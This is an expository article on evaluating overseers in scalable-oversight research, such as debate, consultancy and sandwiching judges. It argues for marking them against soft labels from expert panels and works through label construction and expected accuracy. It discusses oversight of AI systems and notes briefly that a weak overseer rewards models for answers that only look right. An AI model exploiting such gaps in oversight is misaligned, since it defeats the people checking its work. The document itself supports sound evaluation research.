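# Scoring overseers against soft labels from expert panels

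## How overseers are marked, and why one keyed answer can fail

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person or a model that judges the answers an AI system gives. Researchers study overseers because AI systems now produce work that the people responsible for it could not have produced themselves and often cannot check. To test how well an overseer judges, experimenters usually mark its verdicts against a single key, which gives one correct answer per question. Alternatively, they can put each question to a panel of experts and mark the overseer against a soft label, which is the spread of the experts' answers written as a probability distribution over the possible answers. A single key is called a hard label because it puts all the probability on one answer. The two standards are the same when every expert agrees, but they differ on contested items, where the panel is substantially split.

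### Experiments that measure an overseer

The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. It matters particularly for training, because developers train models partly on human or machine verdicts, and an overseer who approves wrong answers rewards the model for answers that merely look right.

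In an experiment on oversight, the overseer must be unable to settle the question alone, or the result reveals nothing about oversight. The experimenter must also know the answer and hide it from the overseer. Some experiments create this gap by withholding information. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) asked people about science fiction stories that they could not read, apart from short quotations. Others rely on a gap in ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges.

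Three designs recur in this work. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to do a task as well as they can without the experts' help. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts did.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in short turns and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

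Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single consultant argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the consultant before deciding. Judges have tended to do worse with a consultant than with a debate, according to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

In Cotra's proposal for sandwiching, live experts do the marking. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) also uses an expert evaluator, who takes no part in producing the work. But Bowman and colleagues, in the first experiment on the design, replaced the experts with the stored answers to two multiple-choice tests. They acknowledged that without experts they could not easily measure the best performance that expert supervision would have reached. Kenton and colleagues made the same substitution. Using stored answers saves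 time and money, but it reduces whatever the experts would have thought about each question to one letter.

### Where the key comes from

In some domains, one keyed answer is enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' programs and their solutions to abstract grid puzzles. A program is marked correct if it passes its test cases, and a puzzle solution if it exactly matches a hidden target grid. Elasky and colleagues picked these tasks after finding that most available benchmarks were either too easy for current models or noisily labelled. Test cases can miss a faulty program, but a panel of programmers would not catch many more.

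Other keys record somebody's judgment, in the simplest case that of the person who wrote the question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put together 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. They took each true statement from a reliable source, such as NASA material on exoplanets, and wrote a false one of similar length and detail. No domain expert verified the statements. Carro and colleagues used only topics with an identifiable true answer, because they needed one to compute the judges' accuracy.

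A majority vote is the common remedy for one author's mistakes. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used one to set the key for *QuALITY*, the reading test that supplied the stories for Michael and colleagues. Each question's writer proposed an answer, then three or five other people read the full text and answered independently. The majority answer became the key, and it differed from the writer's on about 4% of questions. Pang and colleagues dropped any question without a strict majority, along with any that most readers called ambiguous or unanswerable. This removed 883 of 7,620 questions, presumably including many of the contested ones. Even so, when three new readers answered a sample of the remaining questions, their majority vote matched the key only 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on the harder half, which debate experiments favour.

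Medicine often uses an adjudicator. Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is a well-documented case. Specialists grade it from photographs on a five-step scale and often disagree. In the screening study *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists graded each image up to three times, and a senior colleague decided any case on which they still differed. Another method is to have the graders talk until they reach consensus. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared that method with voting. Three retinal specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their majority vote before discussion caught 88.1% of the cases they called moderate or worse afterward, and missed the rest.

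So the same three people produced two different keys from the same photographs. Krause and colleagues regard the later key as better, with some reason, since the discussion exposed dust spots that graders had mistaken for disease and small lesions that they had missed. But in some cases the official definitions did not settle the grade, and the specialists agreed on sharper definitions of their own. Changes in those cases reflect a new convention more than a corrected mistake, and the finished key does not show which changes are which.

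Some keyed answers are also simply wrong. Bowman and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both measured overseers with MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 of its questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Some of the faulty questions had the wrong keyed answer, some had several right options or none, and others were too unclear to answer. In virology, the experts found faults in 57 of the 100 questions they checked. One model ranked 16th on all the virology questions but first when scored only on the sound ones.

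A panel that answers without seeing the key can catch such faults, and it can also confirm that the key is right. Eight chemists did this for 600 questions in *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning. They often disagreed, but their answers mostly supported the key. At least five of the eight chose the keyed answer on 94% of the questions, although the average chemist scored only 73.3%. On 414 questions, two or three chemists were wrong, and in 77.5% of these cases they did not agree on the same wrong option. If another option had been as good as the keyed one, they should have converged on it.

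### What a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote have in common

A majority vote also loses information about disagreement, even when everyone involved is careful. One example is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). For each pair, annotators decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the checked part of the collection, each pair has five labels, and any label with at least three votes becomes the key. The key therefore doesn't show whether all five annotators agreed or split 3–2.

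Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each pair with exactly three votes for the key. The majority answer changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and on 32% of those from a sister collection, MNLI. One pair describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench and then states that she is listening to music. The original annotators had voted 3–2 that the second sentence follows. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that it neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. On another 3–2 pair, the new annotators split 50–50.

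Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose 60% of all qualified people would answer yes to a question. A panel of five drawn at random from them will have a majority for no about 32% of the time. If 95% would answer yes, that happens in about one panel in 900. The vote count helps show which of these situations is more likely, and an experimenter who stores only the key loses that information.

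Nie and colleagues deliberately chose the examples with the closest votes, so their sample overstates how often keys would change in the full datasets. The changed keys make up only about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI one. Their annotators were also screened crowd workers, not specialists. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still describes a majority vote of three to five annotators as the standard source of labels for tests of this kind.

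Suppose two overseers each disagree with the key on ten questions out of a hundred. One disagrees only where the panel voted 3–2, each time giving the answer that two of the five experts chose. The other disagrees only where the panel was unanimous. Both score 90%, and the key can't distinguish them because it doesn't record how the panel voted.

### Marking a choice and marking a probability

In the example used from here on, five experts independently answer a yes/no question. Four say yes and one says no, so a majority vote makes "yes" the single keyed answer.

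An overseer can respond to the question with a chosen answer, yes or no. Marking is then trivial: one point for a match with the key, none otherwise, and the average over many questions is the overseer's accuracy. An overseer can also respond with a probability, such as an 80% chance that the answer is yes. The judges in the debates of Michael and colleagues did this at every turn. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a response, since 51% and 99% both round to yes. (Carro and colleagues asked for a choice and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. That is a third thing, because a rating of 0 meant "not at all confident", whereas a judge with no idea which of two answers is right should give each a probability of 50%.)

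Two scores for probabilities are in general use. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (p − o)²

An overseer who gives yes a probability of 0.8 gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the key is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the overseer gave to the keyed answer. With natural logarithms, the same overseer scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the key is yes and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it is no. Lower is better on both scores. The main practical difference is that the Brier score for one yes/no question can never exceed 1, while the log score is infinite if the overseer gave the keyed answer a probability of zero.

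Both are proper scoring rules, so overseers get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, an overseer who believes that yes has probability q and reports p has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is lowest at p = q. Without the squaring, the overseer could do better by exaggerating. With q = 0.8, an honest report would have an expected penalty of 0.32, but a report of complete certainty would reduce it to 0.20.

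Michael and colleagues reversed the sign of the log score, used base-2 logarithms, and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round the judge requested. A judge who put 80% on the keyed answer after two extra rounds would score −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42.

A proper rule rewards honest belief about whatever the experimenter scores. With a single key, on our example question, that is the outcome of a vote among five experts. Suppose an overseer thinks that each expert independently has an 80% chance of answering yes. The chance that at least three of the five do so is about 94%, so reporting 0.94 minimises the expected score. Reporting 0.8, the overseer's honest estimate of how experts divide on the question, scores slightly worse on average.

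### Earlier uses of panels as a standard

Marking against a panel is older than oversight research, and several fields seem to have arrived at it separately. In medical education, Norman's *Objective measurement of clinical performance* (1985) scored students by comparing the diagnoses, investigations and treatments they listed for a simulated patient with those listed by a criterion group. Later came the script concordance test, in which test-takers judge how a new piece of information changes a clinical judgment. Under the guidelines in *Script Concordance Tests*, the credit for each answer depends on how many panel members chose it. Such tests are still used, and *Pain Management in Older Adults* took its scoring key from the answers of 13 geriatricians. Map-makers who classify land from satellite images had a related problem, because one patch of ground can be partly forest and partly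 grass. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) traces the scoring of maps against such "fuzzy" references to Foody (1996) and Binaghi and colleagues (1999), and remarks that language researchers have largely ignored this work. Language researchers came to soft labels through disagreement among annotators. In their shared competition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the target for each text was the proportion of annotators who chose each label. In image research, *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected probabilities from each annotator instead of a vote.

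None of these fields had to decide whether to trust a person or a model to supervise a more capable AI system. For that decision, it matters a good deal what an overseer should get credit for when the panel splits. On the 4–1 question, that means deciding whether an overseer who sides with the lone dissenter has made an error, and whether one who reports 80% has judged the question better or worse than one who reports certainty.

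## What a soft label stands for and how it is built

Whether the lone dissenter on the 4–1 question has made an error depends on what the 80/20 split measures. It could mean that about 80% of experts would answer yes, or it could be the probability that yes is true. It could also record which answers experts find defensible, in which case even one vote for no is some evidence that no is defensible. Researchers use "soft label" for all three, and the same five votes give a different number for each.

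### What a 4–1 vote can mean

The difference between expert opinion and truth is clearest when the experts can't see the evidence that would settle the question. In endometriosis, tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The problem with the ‘truth’*, point out that scans find the deep form of the disease well but often miss the superficial form, so a clear scan does not rule endometriosis out. Five radiologists could all correctly report that they see no disease on a clear scan. The soft label would then be 100% "no disease", which describes their opinion accurately but is too high as the probability that the patient doesn't have endometriosis. Adding a sixth radiologist would not lower it. Surgery doesn't give a fully reliable answer either, because surgeons overlook some lesions and cannot see others.

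*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes a similar point about classifying bone marrow cells, on which trained pathologists often disagree. An AI system that matches the pathologists' labels 94% of the time does not necessarily match clinical reality that often.

The 4–1 panel's vote share for yes is 0.80. That number describes these five people without any assumptions. It estimates the share of all experts who would say yes only if the experimenter chose the five more or less at random, and even then the estimate is rough because the panel is so small.

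To calculate the probability of correctness, suppose that each expert is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true, that the experts err independently, and that yes and no were equally likely before anyone voted. If yes is true, the chance of these particular votes is 0.8⁴ × 0.2. If no is true, it is 0.2⁴ × 0.8. The ratio of the first to the second is 4³ = 64, so the odds on yes are 64 to 1 and its probability of correctness is 64/65, or about 0.985.

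(That the vote share and the experts' accuracy are both 80% is a coincidence of the example. If each expert were right only 60% of the time, the same votes would give 0.77. If they were right 80% of the time but only one such question in ten had the answer yes, the result would be 0.88.)

Under these assumptions, only the margin matters. A vote of 103 to 100 has the same margin as 4 to 1, so it also gives 64/65. That result is not credible, because if each expert had an 80% chance of being right, about 162 of the 203 should have agreed. Such a close vote is a strong sign that the assumptions are false.

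The weakest assumption is independence. Experts study the same textbooks and look at the same misleading photograph, so they make some of the same mistakes. Suppose that each expert is right 90% of the time on seven questions out of eight, but that the eighth is misleading and each is right only 10% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but a 4–1 vote for yes now gives yes a probability of only 0.874, because there is a one-in-eight chance that the question is misleading and the majority is wrong. A bigger panel hardly helps, since even a thousand unanimous experts could not raise the probability above 0.875. If all four yes-voters took their answer from one source, they count as a single opinion against the dissenter's, and the probability falls to 0.50.

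A third calculation estimates the probability that most experts, including those not on the panel, would answer yes, whether or not that answer is correct. Let θ be the share of all experts who would answer yes. If every value of θ between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the vote, then after four votes for yes and one for no, the probability density of θ is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ). The probability that θ is above one half is then 57/64, or about 0.89. The uniform prior is used for convenience. On a test where experts nearly always agree, most shares lie close to 0 or 1, and the experimenter should start from a prior with that shape.

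| Number for yes | What it describes | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | share of the panel that answered yes | nothing, unless it is to stand for experts in general |
| 0.89 | chance that most experts would answer yes | a randomly chosen panel and a uniform prior on the population share |
| 0.985 | probability that yes is true | independent experts, each right 80% of the time, and even prior odds |
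| 1 | the single key | that the majority is right |

None of these numbers shows whether "no" is a defensible answer, because a vote records only which answer an expert preferred. The four who said yes may think no is a reasonable alternative, or they may think it absurd. Slides for the Technical University of Denmark's course *Summer school 2026 Imperfect and uncertain labels* (2026) place labels on a spectrum from those everyone would accept to those that are unjustifiably wrong. In between are labels that are one of several valid interpretations, and labels that are wrong but unsurprising because the item is difficult. A 4–1 vote could come from either of these middle groups.

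To find out, the experimenter has to ask the experts for every answer they would accept. Researchers have compared these response sets with forced choices in experiments. Suppose all five experts accept yes and four of them also accept no. The acceptance rates are 1.0 for yes and 0.8 for no, which don't add up to 1, so they are not yet a soft label. Rescaling them to 5/9 and 4/9 would suggest a doubt that none of the experts has.

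So an overseer who answers no on the 4–1 question has given a minority answer if the label describes opinion, is very probably wrong if the 0.985 probability is correct, and has made no mistake if both answers are defensible.

### Building a label from votes

An experimenter can build the distribution from simple vote counts, annotators' confidence ratings, or statistical models of how annotators respond. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) mentions all three, and its scoring formulas accept a distribution from any of them. However, the score's meaning depends on how the distribution was built. A good score against counted votes shows that an overseer predicts experts well, but not whether the overseer is usually right.

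The simplest way to build a soft label is to divide each answer's votes by the size of the panel. This works badly for small panels, because a 5–0 vote gives the other answer a share of exactly zero, as if no expert anywhere would choose it.

The usual repair is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over soft labels. It gives some weight to every way in which opinion in the wider population might divide, and most weight to the ways that fit the votes. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, define it by one number for each possible answer:

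μ = γ × (votes for the answer) + α

Here α is a small amount that every answer gets before anyone votes, and γ reflects how much the experimenter trusts the panel. The expected share of an answer is its μ divided by the sum of all the μ's. With γ = 1 and α = 1, the 4–1 panel has μ = 5 for yes and μ = 2 for no. The expected share of yes is 5/7, or 0.71, which is closer to an even split than the raw 0.80. A 5–0 vote gives 6/7, which still allows for one expert in seven to disagree.

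With two answers, these settings amount to the uniform prior used above, so the chance that yes is the more popular answer is again 57/64. Raising γ to 2 has the same effect as counting each vote twice. The expected share rises to 0.75 and the chance that yes leads rises to 0.97, without any new votes. As γ grows without limit, the expected share approaches 0.80 and the chance approaches 1, which is equivalent to using the single key.

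The choice of α matters more when there are many possible answers. The skin study described below has 419. If α were 1, each condition would start with one extra vote, and a condition with four of the five real votes would have an expected share of 5/424, about 1%. A common choice is to divide one extra vote equally among all the answers. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tried this on sentence pairs with three possible answers. A language model trained on smoothed labels from ten annotators matched human opinion almost as well as one trained on labels from a hundred.

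Label smoothing makes labels soft without asking anybody. It takes some weight from the keyed answer and spreads it evenly over all the answers. The amount is the same on every item, so the labels can't show which items are contested. Kohli tested whether models trained on smoothed labels were more uncertain on the items where people disagreed more. This correlation was 0.49 at best, about the same as for training on hard labels, compared with 0.64 for models trained on real votes. The strongest smoothing did slightly better than real votes on the most contested third of the items, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice as large.

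Other methods correct the votes for each expert's known error rate. They aim to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and they assume that every item has one true answer. Kohli warns that they lose information about how people disagree, so they are a poor choice when the label is meant to show that disagreement.

### Asking experts how sure they are

Votes also don't record how confident each expert is. Five experts who each think that yes is 80% likely will vote 5–0, while four who are certain of yes and one who is certain of no will vote 4–1. If the experimenter asks for probabilities and averages them, both panels produce a soft label of 0.80, even though everyone in the first panel is moderately unsure and everyone in the second is certain. To keep this difference, the experimenter has to store the individual answers as well as the average.

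Few studies ask each annotator for a distribution. Collins, Bhatt and Weller did so in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, using photographs of everyday objects and animals. Models trained on their labels did about as well as models trained on earlier labels that had needed many more annotators, but each annotation took considerably longer. The extra time may not be worthwhile with crowd workers, but specialists are hard to recruit, so a few more minutes per question could easily be worth it for an expert panel.

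The next step is to combine the experts' probabilities into one label. Suppose one expert gives yes a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.50. The average of the two probabilities is 0.745. The alternative is to average the log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Here the log-odds are 4.60 and 0, and their mean of 2.30 converts back to a probability of 0.909.

The gap comes from how the methods treat near-certainty. If the first expert had said 0.999, the plain average would barely move, to 0.7495, but the log-odds average would rise to 0.969. An answer of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so it decides the label alone unless another expert says exactly 0, in which case the average is undefined. Anyone who averages log-odds therefore needs to cap extreme answers.

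Averaging probabilities suits a label that describes expert opinion. The average is the chance of getting yes if the experimenter picks an expert at random and then draws an answer from that expert's stated distribution. For a label that expresses the probability of truth, log-odds are more natural, because independent evidence adds up on that scale. The experimenter must still decide whether to add the log-odds or average them. Suppose the prior odds are even and two experts each say 0.9. If they have seen entirely separate evidence, the experimenter should add their log-odds, which gives a probability of 81/82, or 0.988. If they have seen the same evidence and read it the same way, the second opinion adds little and the probability should stay near 0.9. Members of a panel nearly always look at the same photograph or transcript, so adding will usually make the label too extreme.

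Both methods assume that 0.9 from one expert means the same as 0.9 from another. A cautious expert may say 0.7 where a bolder colleague with the same evidence says 0.95, and the bolder one then has more influence on the label without having been right more often. Rating scales are worse, because a 4 out of 5 has no agreed meaning. An experimenter could correct for this by checking each expert's confidence against questions with known answers. But contested items often have no known answers, and experts who are well calibrated on easy questions may not be on hard ones.

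### Keeping only the order

The best-documented response to this problem, from dermatology, is to keep the order of the confidences and discard their size. A dermatologist who sees only photographs of a rash will often give a differential diagnosis, a short list of conditions it might be. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), each dermatologist listed up to three diagnoses and rated confidence in each from 1 to 5. The researchers used the ratings only to rank the diagnoses, giving the first a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. They then added up the weights for each condition across dermatologists and rescaled the totals to sum to 1.

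*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) applies the same weights to 78 cases with three dermatologists each. It leaves out each dermatologist in turn and builds the label from the other two, so that no dermatologist is scored against a label they helped to build. It scores the AI models against the same two-person labels.

The weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are the same whether a dermatologist is nearly sure of the top diagnosis or can hardly choose between two. Stutz and colleagues object that the weights are not based on a model of how experts answer. The order of the steps is also odd. Because the weights are added before they are rescaled, a dermatologist who lists three diagnoses contributes a total weight of 1.83, while one who is confident enough to list a single diagnosis contributes only 1.

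One case that Stutz and colleagues print shows how much this can matter. Six dermatologists looked at a growth on the skin. The main candidates were hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. (Diagnoses in the same place are tied and share its weight.)

| Dermatologist | First place | Second place | Third place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pyogenic granuloma | hemangioma | melanoma |
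| 2 | angiokeratoma | atypical nevus | |
| 3 | hemangioma | melanocytic nevus, melanoma, bruising | |
| 4 | hemangioma, melanoma, skin tag | | |
| 5 | melanoma | | |
| 6 | hemangioma | melanoma | melanocytic nevus |

Under the standard method, hemangioma gets a weight of 2.83 and melanoma 2.33, out of a total of 8.67. The soft label therefore gives hemangioma 33% and melanoma 27%, and reducing it to a single key makes hemangioma the correct answer. Rescaling the individual lists to the same total weight before adding them gives more influence to the fifth dermatologist, who named only melanoma. Melanoma then gets 32% and hemangioma 30%, so the key changes from a harmless growth to a cancer. Neither order of steps is obviously right, and an experimenter who sees only the finished key would not know that it depended on the order.

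The lists also provide something close to a soft label in the third sense. Five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma somewhere, and four listed hemangioma. If the label is meant to record which diagnoses a competent doctor would keep in mind, it should include melanoma, whatever its exact weight.

### The skin-condition study

Stutz and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and Google, set out to measure this sort of instability. Their data come from the dermatology project just described: photographs from clinics in California and Hawaii, 419 possible conditions, and at least three board-certified dermatologists for each case.

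A soft label can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelling process, such as careless or inexperienced annotators, unclear instructions or a panel that is too small. More or better annotators reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the item. If a photograph does not contain the information that distinguishes two conditions, a larger panel will still disagree.

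Their model represents both kinds of uncertainty with what they call plausibilities, a set of probabilities over the 419 conditions for each case. Nobody observes the plausibilities, so the model infers a range of them from the dermatologists' answers. A wide range means high annotation uncertainty. Inherent uncertainty is high when the plausibilities themselves are split between several conditions. For example, votes of 4–1 and 400–100 both point to plausibilities near 0.80 and 0.20. The true values could still be quite different after five votes but not after 500, so annotation uncertainty is lower with the larger panel. Inherent uncertainty is about the same, because the larger panel is just as divided.

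For the ranked lists, Stutz and colleagues compared two ways to infer the plausibilities. One puts a Dirichlet distribution around the inverse-rank weights. The other is the Plackett–Luce model, which, unlike the first, describes how experts answer. Under this model, a dermatologist draws the first diagnosis at random, with chances equal to the plausibilities, then draws the next from the remaining conditions in the same way, and so on. If eczema has a plausibility of 0.5, psoriasis 0.3 and ringworm 0.2, the chance of a list that starts with eczema and then psoriasis is 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. Fitting the model to real lists gives plausibilities that could have produced them. Each method also has a setting for how far to trust the annotators. Stutz and colleagues had no good way to choose its value, so they reported results over a range.

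Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy scores the AI system against many sets of plausibilities drawn from the inferred range, 1,000 per case in this study. The most plausible condition in each set serves as the answer key, and the final score is the average over all the sets. On the 4–1 question, with the uniform prior, an overseer who answers yes would score 57/64, or 0.89, instead of the 1 that ordinary accuracy would give. One who answers no would score 0.11 instead of 0.

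In the case the six dermatologists reviewed, one AI system suggested atypical nevus, hemangioma and melanocytic nevus, but not melanoma. The standard method counts this as a success because hemangioma is the diagnosis in the answer key. The same suggestions score 0.70 under the Plackett–Luce model and 0.52 under the Dirichlet version. Another system suggested both hemangioma and melanoma and scored 1.00 and 0.99, respectively.

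Across the test set, the leading condition was seriously uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. Evaluating the AI systems against the standard key tended to overestimate their performance. When Stutz and colleagues held the trust setting fixed, the share of cases in which a system's three suggestions included the key varied by up to 4 percentage points between the least and most favourable draws, and developers often choose between models on smaller differences.

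The ranking of the four systems also changed when Stutz and colleagues required a system's top two or three conditions to match the panel's, and scores were far lower than on the usual test. The systems were fairly good at including the leading diagnosis but bad at including the alternatives, which scoring against a single answer never tests. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases still had support for more than one risk level.

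Stutz and colleagues found suggestive evidence that much of this uncertainty was inherent. They showed some of the most uncertain cases to two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to annotators' mistakes. For at least 250 cases, placing more trust in the annotators also failed to make the leading condition more certain, which fits that explanation. But two doctors in an informal discussion are a small sample, and the model can't be used to check their judgment. It uses only the annotators' answers, not the photographs, so it can't distinguish an ambiguous image from an easy one that confused people for some other reason.

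Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy accounts only for doubt about which answer leads, so when that doubt disappears it becomes ordinary accuracy. After a 400–100 vote, yes leads in practically every draw, so an overseer who answers no scores about 0, although 100 experts gave the same answer. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and found an example in a set of photographs rated for beauty. With about 222 ratings per photograph, the model almost always left no doubt about whether the average rating was good or poor, even though the raters agreed with each other far less.

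Plausibilities are safer to read as estimates of how a large group of similar experts would answer. Stutz and colleagues want them to approximate the probability of each condition given the photograph, but they infer them as if experts answered at random in proportion to those probabilities. Under that assumption, a condition with a 60% chance of being the right one gets about 60% of the first choices. Real experts who all knew that it had a 60% chance would all put it first, and the model would then infer a probability near 1. Shared errors cause the same problem here as in the 0.985 calculation.

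Even on that reading, replacing the distribution with a vote has a drawback. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), also led by Stutz, measured it on the same kind of skin data. In conformal prediction, an AI system returns a set of possible answers, and the method uses labelled examples to make the sets just large enough to contain the right label at a rate the user chooses. When those examples carried the panel's top diagnosis as a single key and the chosen rate was 72%, the guarantee held for the key, but the sets fell short of that rate by 10% on average when judged against the experts' own annotations.

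### How many experts a panel needs

Chance alone makes small panels unreliable. If 80% of all experts would answer yes, the vote share in a random panel of five has a standard error of 18 percentage points. With ten experts it is 13 points, with 20 it is 9, and with 100 it is 4. To halve the error, an experimenter needs four times as many experts.

In the 2019 project, which used real dermatologists, two panels of three judging the same cases agreed on the leading diagnosis 71% of the time, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists. Panels of three were therefore more consistent than individuals, but a different panel would still have produced a different leading diagnosis in more than a quarter of the cases.

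Kohli's study gives the most direct evidence on larger panels. It uses the 3,113 sentence pairs for which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 labels each. Kohli trained language models on labels from random subsets of the annotators and compared the results with training on all 100, using two measures. The first is distributional match, meaning how close the model's probabilities come to the human vote shares on new pairs. The second is whether the model was most uncertain on the pairs where people disagreed most. The table gives the improvement over training on a single key, as a percentage of the improvement from using all 100 annotators.

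| Annotators per item | Distributional match | Identifying contested items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Distributional match levels off at around ten annotators, and the ability to identify contested items levels off somewhere between 20 and 50. According to Kohli, the match depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few people can estimate fairly well. How contested an item is also depends on the smaller shares, which take more annotators to estimate. Kohli found the same pattern in ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Three annotators gave 90% of the possible improvement in match and 62% of the possible improvement in identifying disagreement.

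These figures come from training, where a model can average out noise over thousands of items, but an experimenter who scores an overseer on a single question cannot do this. Kohli also reports a more directly relevant figure, the correlation between how divided a subset of the annotators was on each item and how divided all 100 were. It was 0.44 for subsets of three, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for 20. The correlation could hardly be high for three annotators on a yes/no question, since they can only split 3–0 or 2–1.

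The right panel size therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. About ten experts per question, and perhaps fewer, are enough for an average score over several hundred questions. An experimenter who wants to identify contested items and study how overseers behave on them should plan for 20 or more, which few specialist panels reach. The exact thresholds may not carry over, because Kohli's annotators were not specialists and the sentence pairs had only three possible answers. Kohli also kept the set of items fixed, so the results don't show whether a limited budget is better spent on more experts per question or on more questions.

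## Expected accuracy: scoring a chosen answer against a randomly drawn expert

The simplest way to mark a chosen answer against a soft label is to award its vote share. On the 4–1 question, an overseer who answers yes gets 0.80 and one who answers no gets 0.20. The average of these awards over a whole test is the overseer's expected accuracy:

expected accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Here N is the number of questions, s₁ is the share of the panel that agreed with the overseer on the first question, and so on. The result is the chance that the overseer's answer to a random question matches that of an expert drawn at random from the panel. (Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy, from the skin-condition study, would award 0.89 and 0.11 on the 4–1 question, because it estimates the chance that an answer is the leading one. Medical examiners who divide an answer's votes by those of the plurality answer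 would award 1 and 0.25.)

Under this measure, an overseer loses less for a miss on a contested question. Giving the less popular of two answers lowers the score for that question by 0.2 if the panel split 60/40, by 0.6 if it split 80/20, and by 1 if it was unanimous. Suppose a large panel is unanimous on 80 questions and splits 60/40 on another 20. Overseer A takes the minority side on ten of the split questions, and Overseer B contradicts the panel on ten of the unanimous ones. Both match a majority-vote key 90 times out of 100, but A's expected accuracy is (80 + 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4)/100 = 0.90, and B's is (70 + 20 × 0.6)/100 = 0.82. If A took the minority side on all 20 split questions, A would match the key ten fewer times than B but still have the higher expected accuracy, 0.88 to 0.82.

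### Averaging the scores instead of the labels

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue for this measure with the example of a company that wants a language model to flag comments that break its rules. The model seems unfit for use because it matches the majority vote of human raters on only 80% of comments, but that figure counts missing a comment that 90% of raters would flag the same as missing one that 60% would flag. They advise, "average the scores, don't score against the average label". The company should score the model against each rater separately and then take the mean, which for chosen answers is the expected accuracy.

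Suppose an experimenter wants to measure how many people would agree with the overseer. For each question, the experimenter draws one expert at random and marks the overseer against that expert's answer. The expected score is, by definition, the quantity the experimenter wants, so the estimate is unbiased. Averaging the scores from several experts makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

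Scoring against a panel's majority vote makes the expected score depend on the panel's size. Suppose that on each question 60% of experts would answer yes. An overseer who always says yes agrees with a randomly drawn expert 60% of the time, but matches the majority of a random panel of three 64.8% of the time and the majority of a panel of five 68.3% of the time. The figure approaches 100% as the panel grows, so adding experts makes the bias worse.

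Both the proof and the advice take the experts' answers as given. An expert who clicks the wrong button adds an error that averaging won't remove, and a panel that differs systematically from the relevant population gives a biased score however many experts it includes.

For this measure, the proof also helps in deciding whether to use more experts per question or more questions. If the number of expert answers is fixed, spreading them over more questions leaves the noise from the experts unchanged but reduces the noise from the choice of questions. One expert per question is therefore the most efficient design for estimating an average score. But a single answer can't show whether a question is contested, and every extra question needs another verdict from the overseer, which is expensive if each verdict follows a long debate.

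### The ceiling and the score of a fellow expert

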